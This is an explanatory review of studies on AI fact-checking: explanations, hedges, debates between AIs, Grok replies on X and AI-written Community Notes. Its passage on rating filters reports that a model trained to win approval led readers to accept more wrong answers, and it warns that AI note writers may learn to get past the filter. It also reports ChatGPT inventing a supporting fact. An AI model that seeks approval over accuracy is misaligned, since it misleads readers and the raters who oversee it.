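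**Opening the evidence took less effort.** A box opens on the same page and shows a paragraph or two, while a link takes people away from the task to a page of unknown length. Warren and colleagues think this was one reason people looked, and note that in an earlier experiment people opened links only about 7% of the time, even for health questions. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) gives some support from another field. In its experiments, people checked a chatbot's statements about data using citations that opened a floating window with the steps and results of the analysis. Compared with no explanation, these citations tended to make people rate correct statements as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate. For incorrect statements, the citations also worked better than showing the computer code, presumably because the window was easier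 to read.

The evidence settled the question more directly for a claim that few parts of Northern Ireland have less woodland than Lagan Valley. The system wrongly called this claim false, with 78% certainty, but one of the two documents was a fact-check that had found it "fair to say". A reader who opened that document could see, without weighing any evidence, that a human fact-checker had reached the opposite verdict. Real readers will often have no such document, especially for new claims.

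In the study by Warren and colleagues, the explanations cited the documents by number, so a reader could check a particular sentence. Kim and colleagues took their explanations from one AI system and their links from another, and didn't show which link was supposed to support which statement.

**Participants could see who the sources were in only one study.** Kim and colleagues showed web addresses, including that of the CIA's World Factbook, so people could be reassured without opening anything. Warren and colleagues' participants could judge a document only by reading it. Many complained about this, and some took statistics as a sign of quality, which a misleading source could easily exploit.

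**The two studies gave participants different choices.** Kim and colleagues' participants had to pick one of two answers, so anyone who rejected the AI's answer had to choose the opposite. Warren and colleagues' participants could ask for more research instead. Someone who thought the verdict was probably right but didn't want to publish it yet would count as not relying on the AI, just like someone who thought it was wrong. Warren and colleagues therefore measured whether people were willing to act on a verdict, not whether they believed it. This difference is one reason participants used only 36% of the wrong verdicts overall in Warren and colleagues' study but agreed with 77% of the wrong answers that came with an explanation and links in Kim and colleagues' study.

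The researchers originally asked participants whether each claim was true or false. They changed the question after a trial with three people, who concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. They also added a limit of five minutes per claim. The new question suits a study of how people use AI advice, but it makes the task less like reading a fact-check online, where the reader simply ends up believing the claim or not.

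#### When short extracts are not enough

Unlike links, extracts can leave out something the reader needs. Irons and colleagues looked separately at simple answers, such as where a study took place, and answers that combined several points, such as a summary of the main findings. For simple answers, accuracy did not differ significantly whether people had the full article, three extracted passages or an AI explanation.

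On the combined answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but not significantly. The two groups' errors seem to have gone in opposite directions, with people given explanations accepting more of the combined answers than people given the article, and people given passages accepting fewer. Those with passages may have rejected answers because they couldn't find support for every part. This analysis was exploratory, but if the result holds for fact-checks, two short documents may be enough for a claim about the number of calories in a scone but not for one about the effects of a law.

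### Whether evidence removes overreliance

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily lead to overreliance when people have access to evidence, and their results do not support a stronger claim.

Every participant in the study could open the evidence, so the experiment tested how explanations affect people who have evidence, but not what the evidence itself did. If the same explanations would have done no harm without the documents, then the documents did not prevent any harm. To show that evidence protects people, a study would need groups with and without explanations, each with and without evidence, and would have to find that explanations do less harm when evidence is available. Kim and colleagues used this design, with links as the evidence, and did not find that explanations did less harm when links were provided.

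The study was also too small to rule out a harmful effect. Verdict explanations raised the use of wrong verdicts by 4.0 points compared with no explanation, and the published test implies a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +13 points. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation to a wrong answer that already had links raised agreement by 8.7 points, which is well within that interval. The two results are therefore compatible, even though only Kim and colleagues found an effect.

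The study had about 70 people per group, and each person saw four wrong verdicts. With that sample, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Detecting a 4-point difference with the same 80% probability would take around 780 people per group. The small number of claims adds uncertainty because everyone saw the same four wrong verdicts, and for at least two of them a single sentence in the evidence was enough to expose the mistake.

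Sun reports that people used the AI's verdict 50% of the time when they said they had relied on the evidence and 64% of the time when they had not. These figures combine right and wrong verdicts, so reading the evidence may have made people more reluctant to use any verdict, including correct ones. People also chose whether to rely on the evidence, and those who trusted the AI less tended to use the evidence more, so lower trust may explain some of the difference.

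Overreliance persisted, whatever the explanations added. People still chose to use more than a third of the wrong verdicts, even though they could open the evidence with one click, had plenty of time to read it and could ask for more research.

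## Two-sided explanations, hedges and questions

Links and documents protect only readers who open them, and most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never did. Other designs change the explanation itself, so people who read nothing else still get some warning that the verdict may be wrong. The explanation can include arguments for both sides, an expression of uncertainty, or a question for the reader.

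### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues compare a two-sided explanation to peer review, where reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides whether to accept it. Seeing objections should make a reader less willing to accept a weak answer.

Their experiment used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and the AI was wrong half the time. People earned 25 cents for each correct judgement of the AI's answers. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and each of the others also saw one addition: a one-sided explanation, a two-sided explanation, the AI's full reasoning text or a summary of that text. The two-sided explanation had up to 250 words for each side.

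| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |

(The paper's own tables differ by about a point in places, so some of these figures differ slightly from those given earlier.)

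In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning text were just as accurate as those who saw the two-sided explanation. Both groups also had the same 21-point gap between how often they accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper also describes the two-sided group as the only one that accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, but the summary group did too.

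The claim about false trust has a similar problem. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation, yet Palod and colleagues write that one-sided explanations and reasoning texts increased it. One-sided explanations made people accept more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers by more, so wrong answers became a smaller share of the answers people accepted. Palod and colleagues acknowledge the answer-only group's high figure in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge.

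The differences are also small for groups of this size. The two-sided explanation's 2.1-point lead in accuracy over the one-sided one is about four judgements out of 200. Its advantage on wrong answers is larger, at 11 points, but a rough 95% interval runs from −3 to 25 points.

People who said they already knew the solution did worse with two-sided explanations (61.5% correct) than with the answer alone (80.0%). People who thought they might solve the problem with more time did better with them (64.0% compared with 47.4%), as did those who could not solve it (56.7% compared with 46.7%). The group who said they knew the solution made few judgements, but a list of objections could plausibly unsettle someone who was already right.

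#### From exam problems to factual claims

Participants could seldom work out the answers to the exam problems themselves, just as most readers of a fact-check don't already know the facts.

However, objections to a math answer differ from objections to a factual claim. In the published example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer mostly listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without showing that the AI had made any of them. A reader with some schooling may notice how weak that is. With a factual claim, the AI can make up a fact to support the wrong side, as ChatGPT did with Joe Torre's ranking.

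This may be why the two-sided explanations lowered accuracy on right answers by only 6 points here, compared with 14 in Si and colleagues' experiment. Another possible reason is that Palod and colleagues' participants could still see the AI's answer, whereas Si and colleagues' participants saw two opposing arguments and no verdict. A third is that people have opinions about politics and health that they don't have about integrals, so everyone can find something to agree with when shown an argument on each side.

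Some researchers use "contrastive" for a different design. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that show how the AI's reasoning differs from the answer a person would probably give. These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than one-sided explanations did, without reducing accuracy. A fact-check could similarly address the mistake a reader is likely to make, without inventing a case for the other side.

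### A debate between two AIs

In a debate, each side can also answer the other. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with 68 Americans in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half of the participants held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers.

Participants first judged whether a claim was true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question either one after each round. In other sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly chosen side. Participants then judged the claim again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and they lasted about 11 minutes on average.

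The table shows the share of correct judgements. The figures for right and wrong advisers are worked out from the published breakdown.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the right side | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the wrong side | 61% | 37% |

The last two rows are close to the 87% and 35% that Si and colleagues found for right and wrong explanations. Being able to question the adviser for several minutes apparently gave people little extra protection.

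People were 10 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, but only because the adviser was wrong about half the time. When the adviser was right, people were 14 points more accurate than they were after a debate.

The advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the second figure was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). When people began with the right answer and faced an adviser arguing against it, those with mainstream views gave it up more often (60% of 76 sessions) than sceptics did (39% of 64 sessions).

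Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with one adviser.

The debaters' replies to each other may have helped. Based on classifications by two language models, debaters presented conflicting evidence on about two-thirds of claims, compared with 43% to 56% for single advisers. But nobody in the experiment read a fixed two-sided explanation, so the benefit could also have come from seeing both sides. If so, a fixed explanation might be more practical, because few people will spend 11 minutes on one claim.

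### Explanations that agree or conflict

Two explanations can also disagree because they draw on different kinds of clues. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, had GPT-4o write two short explanations for claims from PolitiFact. The content explanation discussed the claim's language, such as emotional tone or vague wording. The social explanation discussed the speaker's job, party and record of accuracy, and where the speaker made the claim. Each explanation suggested that the claim was true or false, but participants saw no overall verdict.

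The first study had 213 participants and the second had 231. In the second study, people saw the two explanations one after the other, and the ranges in the table cover both orders.

| Correct judgements | Study 1, COVID-19 | Study 2, COVID-19 | Study 2, politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.7% | 47.7% | 56.5% |
| Content explanation only | 73.1% | – | – |
| Social explanation only | 70.6% | – | – |
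| Both, agreeing | 85.1% | 69–74% | 70–78% |
| Both, conflicting | 60.6% | 32–35% | 22–29% |

Gong and colleagues recommend making the two explanations agree and suggest that a system could rewrite one to fit the other, but they warn that this could make the AI seem more certain than it should be. The warning deserves more weight than the recommendation, because agreement helps readers only if both explanations are right.

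In the first study, each person judged eight claims. The published average and spread for the 41 people who saw agreeing explanations are possible only if 33 of them got seven right and the other eight got six, so nobody got all eight. The most likely reason is that the explanations agreed on the wrong answer for one claim and everyone followed them. If so, the group's 85% accuracy mostly reflects how often the explanations were right.

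When the explanations conflict, one of them must be right, so a reader who picked one at random would be correct half the time. In the second study, people did much worse than that, so they usually sided with the wrong explanation. They also did worse than people who saw no explanation. Gong and colleagues left that group out of their statistical tests and concluded only that conflicting explanations brought no significant improvement. But the figures for conflicting explanations come from particular claims, which may have been harder than the rest.

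People in the first study nevertheless rated conflicting explanations as more useful than either explanation on its own (4.84 out of 7, compared with 4.39 and 4.55). Some participants in the second study described weighing one explanation against the other. Others used whichever one supported what they already thought, and one reported being "very back and forth". Tone of voice and a speaker's reputation are only indirect clues to whether a claim is true, so weighing the explanations carefully could do little to help participants judge it.

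### Hedged wording

An AI can also give one answer with a warning that it may be wrong. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's AI search tool, with links to sources. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could also search the web.

For two of the groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge in half of the answers. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw general ones, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

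| Correct answers | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| AI wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy significantly, but general ones did not. When the AI was wrong, every group that saw AI answers still did much worse than people who saw none.

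People were less accurate when the AI hedged a correct answer, which these averages don't show because they include answers that had no hedge. In the general-hedge group, people got 94.8% of questions right when the AI gave a correct answer plainly and 83.1% when it hedged one. On questions the AI got wrong, the hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. First-person hedges had smaller effects, lowering accuracy from 92.9% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raising it from 43.6% to 52.0% when it was wrong. This breakdown was exploratory.

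The researchers added the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than plain ones. A reader with no other information could not have used the hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones. The hedges probably helped because people could check other sources. People in the first-person group said they had done their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. For someone scrolling past a fact-check who doesn't plan to search, a random hedge would be more likely to reduce belief in right and wrong verdicts alike.

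First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. People who saw them rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges and 3.36 for those who saw general ones. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot has a reason to avoid the wording that worked best. Most participants thought the AI hedged because it had trouble answering the question, but a few thought it was protecting itself from blame. Readers who see hedges that way have less reason to check the answer.

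The exact wording of a hedge can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". (These percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from about 25 responses.) In the medical experiment, by contrast, people still agreed with about 70% of hedged answers. Those answers went on to give a full explanation with sources, which may have outweighed the doubt in the first few words.

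### Questions instead of reasons

The designs so far all give the reader a statement. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) instead turned the AI's explanation into a question, so that readers would have to do the last step of the reasoning themselves.

In one item from Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, the statement was that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, and the reason given was that Britain had repealed a 2010 equality bill. The AI asked whether the failure of one bill in Britain means that no other government action could work. An ordinary explanation would have told the reader that the conclusion doesn't follow.

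MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports an experiment in which 204 participants judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Questions from an AI helped people spot flawed statements better than either no feedback or explanations from an AI that was always right. The questions also made people want more information before making up their minds.

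That second effect may be more useful for fact-checking, since readers who want more information might open sources they otherwise ignore. But people who want to look further also take longer to accept a correct verdict.

The main result is harder to apply to fact-checks. The statement about the equality bill contains everything a reader needs to judge its argument, and the question points to the weak step. But asking whether Joe Torre's 2,326 wins put him third among baseball managers would not help anyone who doesn't know the ranking. It might make them look it up, or just make them doubt the claim.

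The questions that Danry and colleagues tested also came only from a system that was always right. The question about the equality bill is clearly leading. An AI with the wrong verdict could ask an equally leading question to support it, and people may hold more firmly to a conclusion they think they reached themselves. Microsoft recommends the technique but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with a product's actual users.

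### When caution is worth its cost

Two-sided explanations, debates and hedges all made people follow fewer wrong verdicts, and all of them also made people follow fewer right ones. By the earlier break-even formula, a design that raises accuracy by b points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by c points when the AI is right improves average accuracy only if the AI's chance of being right is below

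b / (b + c).

| Change | AI right | AI wrong | Helps if the AI's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided instead of one-sided (Palod and colleagues) | −6 points | +11 points | 64% |
| Two-sided instead of one-sided (Si and colleagues) | −14 | +21 | 60% |
| Debate instead of one adviser (Rahman and colleagues) | −14 | +33 | 70% |
| First-person hedge (*I’m Not Sure, But…*) | −4 | +8 | 69% |
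| General hedge (*I’m Not Sure, But…*) | −12 | +15 | 57% |

The thresholds are rough because most of the groups were small, but all of them are far below the accuracy of a good fact-checker on ordinary claims. If the single adviser in the debate experiment had been right 95% of the time, people would have been about 82% accurate with the adviser and 70% with a debate. Using debates for every claim would make sense only if mistakes on the claims the AI gets wrong were about eight times as harmful as other mistakes.

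The AI could instead use these designs only for verdicts it has reason to doubt. This is difficult because an accurate AI gives far more right verdicts than wrong ones. Suppose it checks 1,000 claims, gets 950 right, and hedges 60% of its wrong verdicts but only 10% of its right ones. It then hedges 30 wrong verdicts and 95 right ones. With general hedges, readers would avoid about 5 errors on the wrong verdicts but make about 11 new ones on the right verdicts.

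If the AI hedged only 2% of its right verdicts, readers would make about 2 new errors and still avoid 5. Whether hedging helps therefore depends heavily on how well the AI can identify its own mistakes. The models Steyvers and colleagues tested had some information about which of their answers were wrong, but their ordinary explanations conveyed little of it.

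## AI fact-checks on social media platforms

On X, AI fact-checks reach the public in two ways. Anyone can tag a chatbot under a post to ask whether the post is true. The chatbot's public reply doesn't need anyone's approval and usually appears within about a minute. AI programs can also propose Community Notes, which X shows under a post only if human raters approve them.

### Asking a chatbot under a post

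In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that a September 2026 revision of the paper lowers the count to 1,555,275.

The main reader of a Grok reply is often the person who asked for it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that replies typically reached only small audiences, based on a sample of 169,137 requests of all kinds from spring 2025. About three-quarters of the users had asked Grok only once.

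Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true". Of the posts Grok answered about, it judged 40% true and 38% false, gave a mixed answer on 20%, and declined to judge the rest.

Under X's rules, only notes that call a post misleading can appear, so Community Notes can't tell users that a post is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them. This limitation matters because the human fact-checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment helped mainly by confirming true headlines.

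Grok's replies are often hard to check, however. Only 30% named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% gave no evidence. Most readers of these replies, like some participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment, see an explanation without links.

#### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

In the first version of their paper, Renault and colleagues compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0%. In the September version, with 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3%.

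Grok went from clearly behind the professionals to about level with them. The choice of model may account for some of the change. In the first version, Grok models accessed through the developer API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did.

These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy. If two professionals disagree about a post, even a bot that is always right will disagree with at least one of them. The percentages therefore can't be compared with the 70% to 75% accuracy that an AI seems to need before its explanations help readers more than source passages do.

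The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one called the post true and the other called it false. They disagreed more mildly on the remaining third. Wack and Warren found much closer agreement when they had a Perplexity model check a sample of Grok's clear verdicts. Excluding claims it could not resolve, the model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Many of the two bots' disagreements may therefore concern posts that are partly true or hard to settle. Agreement does not prove that a verdict is correct, though, because two AI systems can make the same mistake.

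Breaking news and images seem particularly difficult for AI to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes inaccurate and conflicting answers from Grok in an analysis of about 130,000 posts. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), which covers a later conflict in the Middle East, reports that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material but in other cases was right and cited professional fact-checkers.

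#### Effects on belief

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. This is much better than the result DeVerna and colleagues got with saved ChatGPT answers from 2023. But the average does not show how much the incorrect fact-checks misled people.

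### How AI-written Community Notes work

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), members of X's own Community Notes team, describe the process in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

1. Users request a note on a post, or ask Grok under the post whether it is true. These signals put the post on a list of candidates for AI writers.
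2. An AI writer researches the post and either drafts a note with a source or declines to write one.
3. Human contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The rating form tells them that an AI wrote it.
4. An algorithm gives the note "helpful" status, and X displays it, if contributors who usually disagree with each other both rate it well.

A new AI writer must pass automatic checks before contributors see its notes. At least 95% of its test notes must have working links, and at least 98% must be free of abuse. Another model predicts whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. None of these checks tests whether a note is true, so the AI writer and the human raters have to judge that.

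Within a year, AI writers were producing a large share of the notes. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, their share of helpful notes rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026. In June 2026, a single system, X's own Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones. The number of helpful notes per day, from humans and AI together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

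Most of these AI notes add to the notes people write. Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had proposed notes only from AI, and 30% had them only from people.

Both models that draft notes for the Community Writer are versions of Grok. If a user asks Grok about a post and then sees a note under it, the note may come from a closely related model and so may not independently confirm Grok's answer.

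Notes are also slower and rarer than chatbot replies. X displayed a note on 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. When it did, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites earlier research in which notes became visible only after about 80% of a post's engagement had occurred.

Chatbots may draw people away from writing Community Notes. In the three months after Grok's launch, note requests, notes and ratings all fell below the levels projected from earlier trends, according to an analysis by Zhou and Hou that Indicator describes. Other changes on X at the time could also have contributed. If people are switching, they are replacing fact-checks that need human approval with chatbot answers that don't.

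### AI notes compared with human notes

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker built an AI system to write Community Notes and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from ordinary Community Notes contributors.

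The AI notes reached helpful status less often than the human notes (13.07% compared with 18.02%), but they started at a disadvantage. Human contributors can write a note as soon as they see a post, while the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Later notes get less exposure, and the AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes.

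The number of ratings matters because the algorithm pulls every note's score towards zero, and it takes many good ratings to overcome the pull. In simplified form,

score = m × n / (n + k),

where m is how favourable the ratings are on average, n is the number of ratings and k is the strength of the pull. Suppose that k is 10, that two notes are equally good, with m at 0.5, and that a note needs a score of 0.40 to be shown. With 51 ratings the score is 0.42, and X shows the note. With 22 ratings it is 0.34, and X doesn't. (These values are invented.)

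AI notes were also less likely than human notes to end up with "not helpful" status (1.12% vs. 4.13%). This may again be partly because AI notes received fewer ratings, since a note needs ratings to reach either "helpful" or "not helpful" status.

#### Comparisons that allow for timing

To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from contributors who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 compared with 0.18), a significant difference. They also reached helpful status slightly more often (2.40% compared with 1.89%), but this difference was not significant. Both rates are very low because so few ratings remained.

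When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were identical 71.0% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%.

#### Ratings by politics

Community Notes places each rater on a scale based on their past ratings, and the ends of the scale correspond roughly to left and right. Li and Bakker report that left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated AI notes higher than human notes on average. The table shows average ratings calculated from their regression, with 0 meaning "not helpful" and 1 meaning "helpful".

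| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | +0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | +0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | +0.012 |

The AI notes' advantage among right-leaning raters was close to zero and probably within the margin of error. In another version of the regression, which uses each rater's exact position on the scale, the raters furthest to the right preferred the human notes. Although the AI notes were more popular overall, the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning raters was wider for them (0.11) than for the human notes (0.03).

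The choice of sources may be one reason. The AI writer cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes far more often than people did, while people more often cited other posts on X. Raters who distrust mainstream news might not count such sources in a note's favour.

### Notes revised after human feedback

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors suggest changes as they rate it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May, covering 10,600 posts.

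Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context. It rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy, such as what deserves a note. Revised notes generally received higher helpfulness scores than the first drafts. Scores rose most when contributors, especially the more active ones, challenged the draft's main claim. This suggests that some first drafts got the main point wrong, or at least were unconvincing.

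That result is based on 285 revisions for which the researchers could compare scores before and after. Contributors also chose which drafts to comment on, so something other than the kind of suggestion may have caused the improvement.

Despite the revisions, collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by humans or AI alone. De and colleagues identify a shortage of ratings as a major obstacle. Most of the collaborative notes were on posts with no other note, so those posts may have been harder cases or mattered to fewer contributors.

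### What a helpfulness rating does not measure

These field studies measure whether contributors approve of a note, not whether it makes readers' beliefs more accurate, and the two can differ.

Contributors rate the note, not the claim in the post. Nobody asks what they believed before reading the note, so a contributor who already knew the post was false can rate the note helpful without having learned anything. Contributors are also volunteers, who may know or care more than the people who later see the note.

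The AI notes' advantage in Li and Bakker's study seems to come from their sourcing and tone. Raters were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources than human ones, and less likely to call them argumentative or biased. But among ratings that expressed some criticism, raters marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%).

Accurate notes can also get poor ratings. Critical raters tagged 36.6% of the AI notes as unnecessary, often because the AI had treated a joke as a serious claim and corrected it. They tagged 25.7% of the human notes as unnecessary.

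People can also misjudge what helps them, as Gong and colleagues' participants did with conflicting explanations. To measure how AI-written notes affect belief, researchers would have to randomly assign readers to see a post with or without a note, as Drolsbach and colleagues did with human-written notes.

#### What cross-party approval can filter out

Requiring approval from people who usually disagree should filter out obviously slanted notes, since one side will object, and factual errors that either side notices. In research that Miller and colleagues cite, 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But those notes predate the AI writers, and there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines.

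How well the filter works depends on whether raters treat right and wrong notes differently. If e is the share of proposed notes that are wrong, and raters approve a share a of the right notes and b of the wrong ones, then

share of displayed notes that are wrong = eb / (eb + (1 − e)a).

Suppose 10% of proposed notes are wrong. If raters approve 15% of the correct notes and 5% of the wrong ones, 3.6% of displayed notes are wrong. If they approve 15% of both, 10% of displayed notes are still wrong, no matter how politically diverse the raters are.

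The second case is most likely when an error has nothing to do with politics and raters can't see it in the text. Left-leaning and right-leaning readers would be equally unable to spot the made-up ranking in ChatGPT's explanation about Joe Torre. Raters could also approve a note that is accurate in every sentence but leaves out important context.

AI writers may also become better at getting past the filter. X trained one of the Community Writer's models on notes that people had found helpful, and the system discards drafts it predicts people won't find helpful. It also has some checks on evidence, such as comparing a post's images with those in the cited source. But when Wen and colleagues trained a small model to win approval, readers accepted more of its wrong answers. Nobody has yet shown whether the same is happening with Community Notes.

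Requiring approval from both sides also blocks accurate notes. The researcher Renée DiResta built an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterm elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. Officials and the Associated Press disputed the rumour, and people and AI systems proposed notes, but none got enough support from both sides to appear. Notes are therefore least likely to appear on the partisan claims where people disagree most about the facts.

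A proposed note can also spread before contributors finish rating it. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI-written note that wrongly disputed when a video of a protest against Donald Trump was filmed. People shared a screenshot of the note during the rating, and it led to accusations that the broadcaster MSNBC had manipulated its coverage.

### Naming AI as the source

People might react differently to a fact-check if they know an AI wrote it. In Seo and colleagues' first experiment, only the warning from human fact-checkers helped.

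Later research is more favourable to AI. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, ran an experiment with 2,049 people in which false information carried warnings attributed to an AI, fact-checkers, other users or the platform. All four warnings reduced trust in the information, and the AI warning was modestly more effective than the rest. All but the warning from other users also reduced willingness to share it. The AI warning worked better than the others among people with little trust in news organisations, but no better among people with high trust in them.

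People who distrust journalists may see an AI as more neutral, which would explain that pattern. But the experiment tested warnings, and a full explanation gives readers something besides the source to judge.

Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, tested full fact-checks in three experiments with 3,978 people. They described the fact-checks as written by humans, written by AI, or written by humans and retrieved by AI. The fact-checks improved people's ability to tell true from false even when people were told about the AI's role. The named source likewise made no significant difference in Danry and colleagues' 2022 study.

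Naming a particular chatbot can have a different effect from the word "AI". When Renault and colleagues told participants that a fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded differently. Naming Perplexity did not divide them this way, even though both bots have a partisan following on X. People who ask Grok for fact-checks there are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity.

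Grok's public association with Elon Musk, X's owner, may explain the difference, though the experiment did not test this. The bot's identity could matter more than the slant of its answers, which had little effect in He and colleagues' study of politically slanted chatbots.

This gives AI-written notes a possible advantage over Grok's replies. The replies appear under Grok's name, so readers know the source. Miller and colleagues mention an AI label for notes only on the rating form and the note's own page. Someone who reads just the note under a post may not learn that an AI wrote it, even when the AI is a version of Grok.
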